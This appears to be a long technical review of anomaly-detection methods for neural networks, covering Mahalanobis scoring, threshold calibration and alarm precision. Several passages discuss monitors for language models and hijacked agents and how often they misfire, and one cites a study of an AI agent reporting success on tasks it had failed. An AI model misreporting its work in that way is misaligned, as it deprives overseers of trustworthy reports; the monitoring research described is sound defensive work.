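A Mahalanobis detector can work well on one network and badly on another with similar classification accuracy. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two image transformers on NINCO, a set of photographs that show none of ImageNet's thousand classes, and the more accurate network gave the worse detector. On SwinV2-B, which classifies 87.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, the detector caught 41.8% of the NINCO photographs at a 5% false positive rate. On a ViT-B with an accuracy of 84.5%, it caught 68.7%. (The paper reports the percentage missed instead.)

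### Why the length of the activations matters

The activations of a layer form a vector, which has a direction and a length. The length, written ‖f(x)‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. If the activations of class c were Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, their squared length would stay close to

‖μ_c‖² + (sum of the variances on the diagonal of Σ)

because random variation largely averages out over a thousand or so activations. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B, and the lengths of these samples hardly varied. The real lengths varied far more, both between classes and within them. The classes also differed in their spread, although the detector assumes one covariance for all. On a measure of this mismatch, SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the ViT-B only 0.05.

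A made-up example shows how this affects detection. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, and there is one class, whose mean has length 20 and whose variance is 1 in every direction. A normal input then has a squared distance of about 1,000 from the mean, give or take 45, and a length of about 37. Now take two anomalies that point in the same direction, at right angles to the class mean, with lengths of 10 and 40. Their squared distances are

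10² + 20² = 500 and 40² + 20² = 2,000

The long one stands out, but the short one looks more normal than practically any normal input.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every vector by its length before doing anything else:

f̃(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

Dividing each vector by its length turns the two anomalies into the same vector, just as (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). The engineer also has to scale the training data and re-estimate the mean and covariance. Both anomalies then score about 2,050, while normal inputs still average 1,000.

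SwinV2-B behaved like the example. Short vectors received low anomaly scores whether the picture was normal or not, and many NINCO photographs had short vectors. The detector caught more anomalies when Müller and Hein lengthened the anomalies' vectors, and fewer when they shortened them. The same effect explains why Mahalanobis detectors often accept a plain black picture as normal, since pictures with little variation in colour tend to produce small activations. Synthetic images of this sort were used in 17 tests, which a detector failed if it missed at least 10% of the images. The plain distance failed 5 tests on a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP transformer. With unit-length vectors, it failed none on any of the three.

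The full experiment tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of anomalies. The table gives average recall at a 5% false positive rate for a few of the networks.

| Network | Accuracy | Recall, plain distance | Recall, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 58.4% | 73.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 86.7% | 60.2% | 67.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.6% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 84.5% | 74.3% | 71.7% |
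| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 80.9% | 50.5% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 4.5% | 55.5% |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4% | 57.5% | 65.1% |

Scaling raised recall on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with augreg, a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation. Their vectors already had the lengths expected under a Gaussian, so scaling had little to correct. Scaling also removes information about length, so an anomaly whose vector differs from those of normal inputs only in length can no longer be detected. But the largest loss was 2.9 points, while the contrastively trained ResNet-50 gained 51.

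Scaling vectors to unit length explains only part of the result. The nearest-neighbour detector has done this since 2022, yet it averaged only 51.1% recall on the same 44 networks. Accounting for how much the data vary in each direction adds another 14 points. ViM, which combines the residual with the class scores, averaged 58.1%. Scaling helped the relative Mahalanobis distance less, raising its recall from 58.2% to 61.1%, and on a ResNet-101 it lowered recall from 44.4% to 33.2%.

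### Geometry that predicts success

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for properties of the normal data that predict whether a network suits the detector. They tested 22 transformers from seven families, among them CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv2, on the same five anomaly sets. Average recall with the plain distance ranged from 43.5% to 74.7%. The network with the lowest recall was an EVA-02 trained on a larger version of ImageNet but never fine-tuned on the thousand classes that served as normal data. The relative distance raised its recall to 63.3% and helped most networks without this fine-tuning, but it lowered DINOv2's recall from 66.2% to 58.6%.

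Two properties together tracked the results. One is the local dimension of the data, which is the number of directions in which an input's neighbours spread out. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it, and on a plane it quadruples the number. The estimate uses r_j, the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, for the k = 50 nearest neighbours:

local dimension = −1 / [average over j of ln(r_j / r_k)]

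Averaging this over the dataset gives m. The other property is how quickly the within-class variances fall off. To measure it, Janiak and colleagues sort the eigenvalues of the shared covariance from largest to smallest and fit a straight line, with slope s, to their logarithms. For example, eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give a slope of −0.69. The product m·|s| predicted detection across the networks, with recall tending to be higher when the product was lower.

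The correlation is more convincing than the explanation for it. Janiak and colleagues argue that the lower a network's local dimension, the more compact its classes need to be. They also read a steep slope as a sign of compact classes. But a steep slope raises the product, which should then mean worse detection.

They use the same product to tune the normalisation. Their version has an adjustable exponent β:

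f_β(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖^β

The new length is ‖f(x)‖^(1−β), so β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. For vectors of length 10 and 40, β = 0.5 gives lengths of 3.2 and 6.3, which reduces the ratio from 4 to 2. A negative β increases the ratio (β = −1 gives 100 and 1,600), and β = 2 reverses the order, giving 0.1 and 0.025.

To choose β, an engineer uses only normal data to compute m·|s| for values of β from −2 to 2, then picks the β at which the product differs most from the average of its values at −2 and 2. For most networks the product is at a maximum there, which is odd because low values were better when comparing networks. Janiak and colleagues reply that a pattern across networks need not hold within a single network as β varies. That is correct, but it means that only the rule's results support it.

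The gains are modest. Over 21 networks, average recall was 59.6% without scaling, 62.4% with unit length and 62.8% with the chosen β, so most of the average gain came from unit length, which needs no tuning. The chosen β beat both fixed settings on 10 networks and did worse than the better of them on 7. On a CLIP transformer, recall rose from 66.5% without scaling to 72.2% with unit length and 73.6% with the chosen β. On a large EVA-02 network, the chosen β lowered recall from 63.0% without scaling to 59.8%. The best β also depended on the anomalies, so a single value per network can't be best for all of them. Janiak and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their reliance on ImageNet and vision networks.

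### Using the middle layers

All of these results use only the last layer before the output. Middle layers hold information about edges, textures and parts that the last layer may have discarded, and *Leveraging Intermediate Representations* (2025) finds that they are often more informative than the logits for OOD detection. With the Mahalanobis distance, however, adding earlier layers improved detection in Lee and colleagues' experiments on house numbers but worsened it in Wang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet.

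Weighting the layers is difficult. Lee and colleagues' method needs examples of anomalies to set the weights, as *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) notes, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) shows how much the weights depend on the choice of examples. It fitted weights for the four blocks of a ResNet using one anomaly set at a time, then tested them on all the sets. Shallow blocks received the most weight on one medical benchmark, middle blocks on another and deep blocks on ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, NINCO and SSB-Hard, led to different weights.

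Several newer methods try to do without such examples. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the representations from several layers of a pre-trained transformer, weighting each layer by its calculated importance, and measures one Mahalanobis distance in the combined space. This is possible because a transformer's layers all produce representations of the same length. *MM++* describes this procedure differently, as a weighted sum of a separate distance for each layer, with weights that depend on variance.

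The two versions can give different results. Suppose an anomaly shifts an activation up by three standard deviations in one layer and down by three in another. Averaging the layers first cancels the shifts, so the distance is zero, while adding the two squared distances gives 9 + 9 = 18. If both shifts are upwards and the layers vary independently, each method gives 18. Averaging first takes less computation because it needs only one covariance matrix, but it can miss anomalies whose shifts cancel.

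Wei and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing detectors on pre-trained transformers, with and without fine-tuning, and on datasets where some classes have far fewer examples than others. When training data are available, they recommend fine-tuning only a small part of the network, which balanced classification accuracy against detection. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) also finds useful signals in the middle layers, and selects layers by an entropy criterion that requires no training. *MM++* scales each layer's vectors to unit length before fusing them, so that a layer with large activations can't dominate.

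An older method avoids weights altogether. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) computes the Mahalanobis distance at each layer and converts it into a p-value, which is the share of normal inputs that lie at least as far out at that layer. Fisher's formula then combines the p-values:

T(x) = −2 · [ln p₁(x) + ln p₂(x) + … + ln p_L(x)]

An input with p-values of 0.5 at three layers has a score T of 4.2. If one of the three drops to 0.001, T rises to 16.6, so a strong signal in one layer can be enough to flag the input. The textbook threshold for T assumes that the layers are independent. A network's layers are not, so the threshold has to be set from the scores of normal inputs. Combining p-values this way improved on the results of Lee and colleagues' detector by 2.82% without using examples of anomalies or perturbing the inputs. The method kept one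 covariance shared by all classes. Giving each class its own made detection much worse on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class.

It is still unclear whether the middle layers are worth using on a large modern network. Müller and Hein note that users of the Mahalanobis distance have mostly returned to the last layer, and they get strong results with it themselves. The case for earlier layers is strongest when anomalies differ from normal inputs in texture or imaging conditions, as in the medical benchmark where shallow blocks did better.

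### How training changes the ranking of detectors

How a network is trained affects which detector works best, even when the architecture and dataset are fixed. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They used eight anomaly sets, ranging from images similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images. Among networks up to the standard recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to give better detection (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among networks above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which makes a classifier resist small malicious changes to its input but lowers its accuracy.

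The type of anomaly explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Without the near sets, which are hard for every detector, the share due to the pairing rose to 33%. A detector's average score across networks is therefore a rather poor predictor of its score on any one network.

SCALE and ReAct, which rescale or clip a network's activations before computing the class scores, are sensitive to how the network was trained. SCALE had the best average rank of all 21 detectors, 5.15, but its results varied widely and were at or near their best on the standard network. Training recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which use blends of pictures, compress the feature space and change the activation patterns that these detectors rely on. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses statistics from many layers, had an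 average rank of 6.54, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower on other networks than on the standard one. For networks with unusual or heavily regularised training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend GRAM, nearest neighbours or the relative Mahalanobis distance.

Krumpl and colleagues also separated normal images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. The highest class probability distinguished anomalies from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with only 0.677, so it partly measures whether the network is making a mistake rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. Nearest neighbours scored 0.891 and 0.840, and GRAM scored 0.897 on both. The detectors with adjustable settings were tuned on a validation set containing anomalies, so they may do worse, and the ranking may change, for an engineer who has no anomalies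 to tune on.

Neural collapse accounts for part of this dependence on training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, and on a fine-tuned transformer, and measured each network's collapse in eight ways. One measure is the mismatch between the class means and the last layer's weights, which is zero under full collapse. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. On VGG-13, logit scores worked best for near anomalies, and scores that compare the input with class means or class boundaries became more competitive as the anomalies became less similar to the training data. On the transformer, the best scores measured the part of an input outside the subspace of the normal data, as ViM's residual does.

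The detectors also ranked similarly on networks with similar collapse measures, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the type of training. The association held after Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier controlled for accuracy. It doesn't prove that collapse changes the ranking, though they cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues that controlled the degree of collapse during training. In that experiment, stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made the features less useful for new data.

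Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which detectors would work well from the collapse measures alone. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist about eight of the 22 detectors for each ResNet-18. They then measured the performance gap between the best shortlisted detector and the best of all 22. This gap was 55% smaller for near anomalies and 80% smaller for far ones than when they always used the strongest single detector.

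That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a list of eight has eight chances to contain a good detector. Compared with a random list of the same length, which is a fairer baseline, the reduction was 36% for near anomalies and 65% for far ones. The engineer must still pick one of the eight. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted list did about as well as a random one, so the method has so far worked only between closely related convolutional networks.

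Their results on normalisation are easier to apply. On ImageNet, the unit-length Mahalanobis distance was the best of all the detectors in 34% of comparisons, and the plain distance in 6%. On smaller datasets, the unit-length version beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but other detectors usually did better than either. Keeping only the directions with the most variance also improved the plain distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks.

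### Choosing without examples of the anomalies

An engineer can make most of these choices with normal data alone, by fitting the means and the covariance on the training inputs and running the checks on a separate set of normal inputs.

If several networks are suitable, the engineer can compute m·|s| for each and prefer those with lower values. This is only a tie-breaker, since the evidence comes from transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy is a poor substitute for m·|s| once a network has reached an ordinary level of accuracy.

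The next decision is whether to scale the vectors to unit length. To check, the engineer can draw samples from the fitted Gaussians and compare their lengths with those of the real vectors. If the real lengths vary much more, scaling is likely to help, as on SwinV2-B, where it raises recall by 15 points. If the lengths match, the vectors can stay as they are, as on the augreg ViT-B, where scaling lowers recall by 2.6 points. When the comparison is unclear, scaling is the better choice because it rarely does much harm. Tuning β can wait, since it adds little on average.

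The Mahalanobis distance on unit-length vectors is a sensible default for a large image classifier. ViM is a useful second detector for a fine-tuned transformer, and nearest neighbours for a network with an unusual training recipe. If the two detectors rank the held-out normal inputs very differently, the inputs they disagree on are worth examining. Agreement is only weak evidence that they work, since both may miss the same anomalies.

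The last layer is the place to start. If changes in texture or imaging conditions matter, the engineer can add earlier layers by combining the layers' p-values, which requires no learned weights. Learning weights from some other set of anomalies is risky because the weights will be fitted to that set.

Finally, the engineer runs the detector on black, single-colour and noise images, which anyone can generate without knowing what the real anomalies will look like. If these images score as normal, the problem is in the features or the scaling, and changing the threshold won't fix it. A detector can pass this test and still miss many near anomalies. With unit-length vectors, SwinV2-B passed all 17 synthetic tests and caught 98.4% of the iNaturalist photographs, but only 38.0% of the near anomalies in SSB-Hard.

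## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

SwinV2-B's recall of 38.0% on SSB-Hard was measured at the threshold where the detector flags 5% of normal inputs. Researchers running a benchmark can find that threshold afterwards from the normal inputs in the test set, but an engineer has to set it before the detector goes into use, usually without examples of the anomalies. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that normal data are enough to set a tolerable false positive rate, but that trading off false alarms against misses would also require known anomalies. Engineers therefore usually choose a false positive rate, find the threshold that produces it, and accept the resulting recall.

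### Why the fitting data give the wrong threshold

A mean and covariance fit the inputs they were estimated from better than they fit new ones, so new normal inputs tend to have larger distances. In the earlier example with 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, the difference is so large that a threshold just above 99% of the training distances would flag almost every new normal input. Training the network increases the difference further, because it pulls the activations of the training images towards their class means.

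An engineer with a calibration set of trusted normal inputs should therefore split it, fitting the detector's statistics on one part and setting the threshold from the scores of the other. The network should not have been trained on the second part either. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured the effect of setting thresholds on training data in 96 settings with image, text and document models. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of normal inputs flagged 19.4% when set on training data and 10.0% when set on held-out test data. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between the training and test data, mainly in their variance. Statistics that fit the training data too closely would also produce a difference in variance, so the two causes are hard to separate.

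Splitting a small dataset leaves few examples in each part. Min and colleagues had 200 clean prompts, so they left out one at a time, used the other 199 to refit the covariance that combines the layers, and scored the one left out. This reduces the bias, but their monitor still flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts on average when the target was 10%.

### The conformal rule

Suppose the engineer has n held-out calibration scores and wants a false positive rate of at most a. The conformal rule is to sort the scores from smallest to largest and use as the threshold the one with rank

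k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up

The detector then flags any input that scores above the threshold. With n = 200 and a = 1%, the rank is 201 × 0.99 = 198.99, which rounds up to 199, so the threshold is the 199th smallest score, or the second largest.

If a new normal input comes from the same distribution as the 200 calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/201, or 0.995%. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. However, the number of calibration inputs limits how low the target can be. For a = 0.1%, the threshold would be the 201st smallest of 200 scores, which doesn't exist, so the engineer would need at least 999 calibration inputs.

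The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and the false positive rate varies from one set to another. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) describe this variation in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. If l is (n + 1)a rounded down, the rate follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution. In the example this is Beta(2, 199), which has a mean of 0.995% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. About 40% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%, and about 9% give a rate above 2%. An operator who keeps using a set with a high rate will keep getting too many false alarms.

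More calibration data reduce this variation. The standard deviation is roughly the target divided by √(na), so 10,000 inputs would bring it down to 0.1 points. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tested the rule on simulated data with 250 to 2,500 calibration inputs and obtained rates of 0.63% to 1.10% for a target of 1%. These rates are probably averages over the 20 repetitions, since single sets of 250 would vary more.

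An engineer can also ask for a threshold that keeps the false positive rate below the target with a stated confidence. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that this stronger guarantee needs a more conservative threshold, and typically more data, than the average one. With 200 scores, even setting the threshold at the largest one gives only 87% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%. Reaching 90% confidence takes 230 scores.

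Schirmer and colleagues' monitors check a language model's output repeatedly as the model writes it, so each safe output has many chances to cause a false alarm. If each check had a 1% false positive rate and the checks were independent, 50 checks would flag 39% of safe outputs. Schirmer and colleagues therefore count a safe output as a false alarm if any of its scores crosses the threshold. To set that threshold, the engineer can apply the conformal rule to the most suspicious score from each calibration output.

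None of this guarantees the same false-alarm rate for every kind of normal input. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which Anthropic trained to block dangerous requests and replies, wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26.05% of those in a harder one.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a service receives one million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are anomalous, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 900 anomalies and 9,990 normal inputs, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. With a calibration set of 200, the false positive rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, or about 7,000 false alarms a day.

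The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of inputs that are anomalous, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Lowering F to 0.1% while keeping recall at 90% gives 900 real alarms and 999 false ones, a precision of 47%. With F at its original 1%, even perfect recall would raise precision only to 9%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. He assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With 70% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson expected that security staff would soon learn to ignore such alarms, even if they had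 time to investigate them all.

Test sets often hide the problem because they contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They also tested detectors that read records of an agent's actions rather than its activations. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the normal sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to resemble attacks. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the attack rate and the kind of normal input.

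Bates and colleagues show how to limit the share of false alarms directly when inputs arrive in batches. Each input gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

To keep the share of alarms that are false at or below q on average in a batch of m inputs, the engineer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Flagging 1,000 inputs out of a million with q = 10% requires p-values of 0.0001 or less, which takes at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

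### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates, including many too high for any operator to accept. Suppose the scores of normal inputs and anomalies follow two bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the mean for anomalies is 2.33 standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then 0.95. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for normal inputs, which is the mean for anomalies, so recall is 50%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, recall is 22%.

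On the same million inputs a day, this detector does much worse than one whose recall stays at 90%:

| False positive rate | Recall | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 50% | 500 | 9,990 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 222 | 999 | 18% |

A detector with a lower AUROC can be the better choice. Suppose another detector scores half of the anomalies above every normal input but can't distinguish the other half from normal inputs. Its AUROC is 0.75, yet it catches half of the anomalies at a 0.1% false positive rate, more than twice as many as the detector with an AUROC of 0.95.

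Many papers also report "FPR95", which isn't the figure an operator needs either. Papers differ on which class is positive, so it can mean either the share of anomalies missed when the detector flags 5% of normal inputs, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), or the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. In the bell-curve example, both are 25%, and reaching 95% recall would produce about 248,000 false alarms a day. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, found that the Mahalanobis distance had a high false positive rate at 95% recall even though its AUROC was useful for some kinds of anomaly. For a deployment decision, the most useful figure is recall at the false positive rate the operator can tolerate.

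### When normal traffic changes

The conformal guarantee no longer holds once new normal inputs stop resembling the calibration set. For example, a monitor calibrated on English prompts may flag harmless Swahili prompts. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on agents working in four domains and tested it on a fifth, where the agents used unfamiliar tools. With the threshold unchanged, its false positive rate was between 50% and 72%, depending on the domain left out, compared with 12% to 32% when training had included that domain.

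A change in the overall alarm rate is one warning sign. The detector in the example with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate should flag about 1.1% of inputs. If it starts flagging 3%, either normal traffic has changed or anomalies have become more common. Statistical tests for drift can also monitor the scores, but they cause false alarms too. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), one common test raised an alarm on nearly every one of 30 days when it had fewer than 200 samples a day. A standard correction for repeated testing reduced false alarms in the statistical tests but made them less sensitive to real drift.

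Recalibrating on recent unlabelled traffic is a limited remedy because the unusual inputs could be either anomalies or normal inputs. Balachandran proves that this ambiguity limits any method without labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recent inputs are anomalies that look just like the most unusual tenth of normal inputs. The other 950 include 95 such normal inputs, making 145 that look alike. Without labels, a detector can't distinguish this case from one where normal traffic has drifted and all 1,000 inputs are normal. To flag no more than 10% of normal inputs in either case, it can flag only 100 of the 145, so it catches at most 69% of the anomalies on average.

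Labels remove this ambiguity. People can check a random sample of recent inputs and recalibrate the threshold on the ones they judge normal. This takes regular work, and each sample must include enough normal inputs for the target false alarm rate, which means at least 999 for a rate of 0.1%.

### What to do with an alarm

Refusing an input is the only response that reliably prevents harm before a person has reviewed the input. Min and colleagues' monitor, for instance, returns a safe fallback message before the model has written anything. But every false alarm turns away a legitimate user, which at a 1% false positive rate means 9,990 refusals a day in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practicality, and that a newer one flags 0.05%.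 With an image classifier, refusing also discards correct answers, such as a car recognised at night. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that such monitors should be judged by how many wrong predictions they discard.

Adding a second detector that uses more compute can reduce the number of refusals. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used two thresholds on the score of a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations. The system accepted inputs below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the uncertain 8% in between to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though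 the error bars were wide.

Suppose a second detector in the example confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 810 real alarms and about 100 false ones, which raises precision from 8% to 89% but lowers recall from 90% to 81%. The gain will be smaller if both detectors flag the same normal inputs. Losing real alarms can be serious. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that a language model reviewing security alerts cut false alarms to two or three a day but also dismissed real attacks.

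Human review is even more expensive. At two minutes each, 10,890 alarms take 363 hours, a full day's work for about 45 people. An operator with fewer reviewers can set the threshold so that they receive only as many of the highest-scoring inputs as they can check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used this approach to find cases in which an AI agent reported success on a task it had failed. Reviewing the highest-scoring 10% of runs found 72% of these failures, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms, which implies that about 7% of all runs were such failures. If only one input in a thousand were anomalous, reviewing 10% of inputs would produce at least 99 false alarms for every real anomaly found.

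Logging an alarm without acting on it takes little effort and preserves evidence for an investigation, but it doesn't stop an attack in progress. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

If a reviewer decides that an alarm was false, the engineer can add the input to the normal data so that the detector learns to accept similar ones. If the reviewer is wrong, the detector could learn to accept similar attacks. The input should go into the data used to fit the detector's statistics, not into the calibration scores that set the threshold, because those scores should come from a random sample of normal traffic. Adding ten false alarms to 200 calibration scores would move the threshold to the second highest of the 210, close to the top of the false alarms.

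Letting the detector update itself without a reviewer is riskier. Balachandran tested detectors that store inputs they judge anomalous. When real anomalies were rare and arrived in bursts, normal inputs soon made up more than 90% of the store. Each wrongly stored input made similar normal inputs look anomalous, so the detector stored those too, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. For detectors that added normal-looking inputs to a store of normal data, AUROC fell by 0.026. Judging every candidate against a fixed reference set prevents this feedback, but updating may bring little benefit, since even adding thousands of truly normal inputs changed AUROC by less than 0.005.

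## Checking whether several models place an input alike

Every score so far comes from the activations of one network. If that network puts an unfamiliar input inside a familiar cluster, changing the threshold won't help. A separately trained network may put the same input somewhere else, and a detector can use the mismatch as an anomaly score. This works only if the networks place normal inputs in largely the same way and anomalies less consistently.

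### What separately trained networks have in common

Li and colleagues use the term convergent learning for the tendency of separately trained networks to learn the same features. The filters in their copies of AlexNet matched only partly, and some matched much worse when no two filters could share a match. One possible reason is that the networks use different numbers of filters to represent the same thing. For example, one network might have six filters for faces and another five, which would leave one filter without a counterpart. A detector therefore can't simply subtract one network's activations from another's.

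Comparing neighbours avoids this problem. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) took a set of photographs and, for each one, listed the photographs closest to it in each model's feature space. They measured agreement between two models by how much their lists overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed more with one another than weaker models did. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models. They hypothesise that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

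*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed this claim by showing that two features of large models inflate similarity scores. On many measures, even unrelated representations appear similar if they have enough dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's. After they corrected for this effect, most of the rise in similarity with model size disappeared on measures that compare whole feature spaces. Inputs still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match.

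*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the study connected all the inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length. More capable models tended to share more of these links. Agreement on both neighbours and links weakened when the distances also had to match.

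Agreement between vision and language models depends heavily on the number of reference examples. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with those in a language model. The overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 reference examples to 0.8% with 15 million. With more examples available, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car. Both are reasonable neighbours, but they are different examples. The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew when both models took the same kind of input.

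Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) defend part of the original claim in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. Among newer language models, those that scored higher on a knowledge test still agreed more with a vision model when captions were detailed and clean (a correlation of 0.66, against 0.46 and 0.26 on two sets of short captions). Their baselines are more useful for building a detector. Models of the same kind shared about half of their ten nearest neighbours, while separately trained vision and language models shared at most a little over 30%. An engineer should therefore compare models that take the same kind of input, and expect substantial disagreement even on normal inputs.

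### Seventeen sets of shifted images

The most direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs reduce agreement comes from Kapoor and colleagues. They trained pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using two ResNet and two VGG designs. For each layer, they took one number per filter, the activation at the centre of the image. This gives a table X₁ for one network and X₂ for the other, with a row for each image. They then looked for the transformation M that brings one table closest to the other:

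minimise ‖X₂ − M(X₁)‖²

The alignment score is the correlation between X₂ and M's transformation of X₁. The score has three versions, which differ in the transformations they allow. The linear version allows any weighted sum of the activations, the Procrustes version allows only rotations and reflections, and the permutation version allows only reordering. Kapoor and colleagues fitted M on four-fifths of the images and computed the score on the rest, repeating this five times.

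On ordinary ImageNet pictures, all three scores were highest in the early layers and fell with depth. The linear score was only slightly higher than the Procrustes score, so a rotation accounts for most of the difference between two networks. Permutation scores were lower but still substantial, so many individual filters had counterparts in the other network. But in image transformers, randomly rotating one network's axes left the permutation score about the same, so their individual activations don't have such counterparts. A rotation preserves distances and angles between inputs, which is another reason to compare neighbours.

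Kapoor and colleagues compared the networks on the 17 shifted sets using Procrustes scores and found that early layers stayed aligned while later ones diverged. The later layers were also more aligned on sets where the networks were more accurate, and this correlation grew with depth. A pair of ResNet-50 networks trained without labels showed the same divergence.

They describe the deeper layers as diverging in proportion to the shift, but they infer the size of the shift mainly from the loss of accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, so the pictures must show things the networks were trained to recognise. The result therefore applies to changes of appearance, such as a different artistic style, and doesn't show whether networks also diverge on objects from new classes. Using one position per filter may also understate the alignment, because a feature at a slightly different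 position in one network would look like a mismatch.

None of this gives a score for a single image. A rotation can always turn one network's vector for an image to point in the same direction as the other network's, so alignment is informative only when the same rotation has to fit many images. An engineer could fit the rotation on normal images and then measure how badly it fits a new image, but Kapoor and colleagues measured alignment over whole sets of images.

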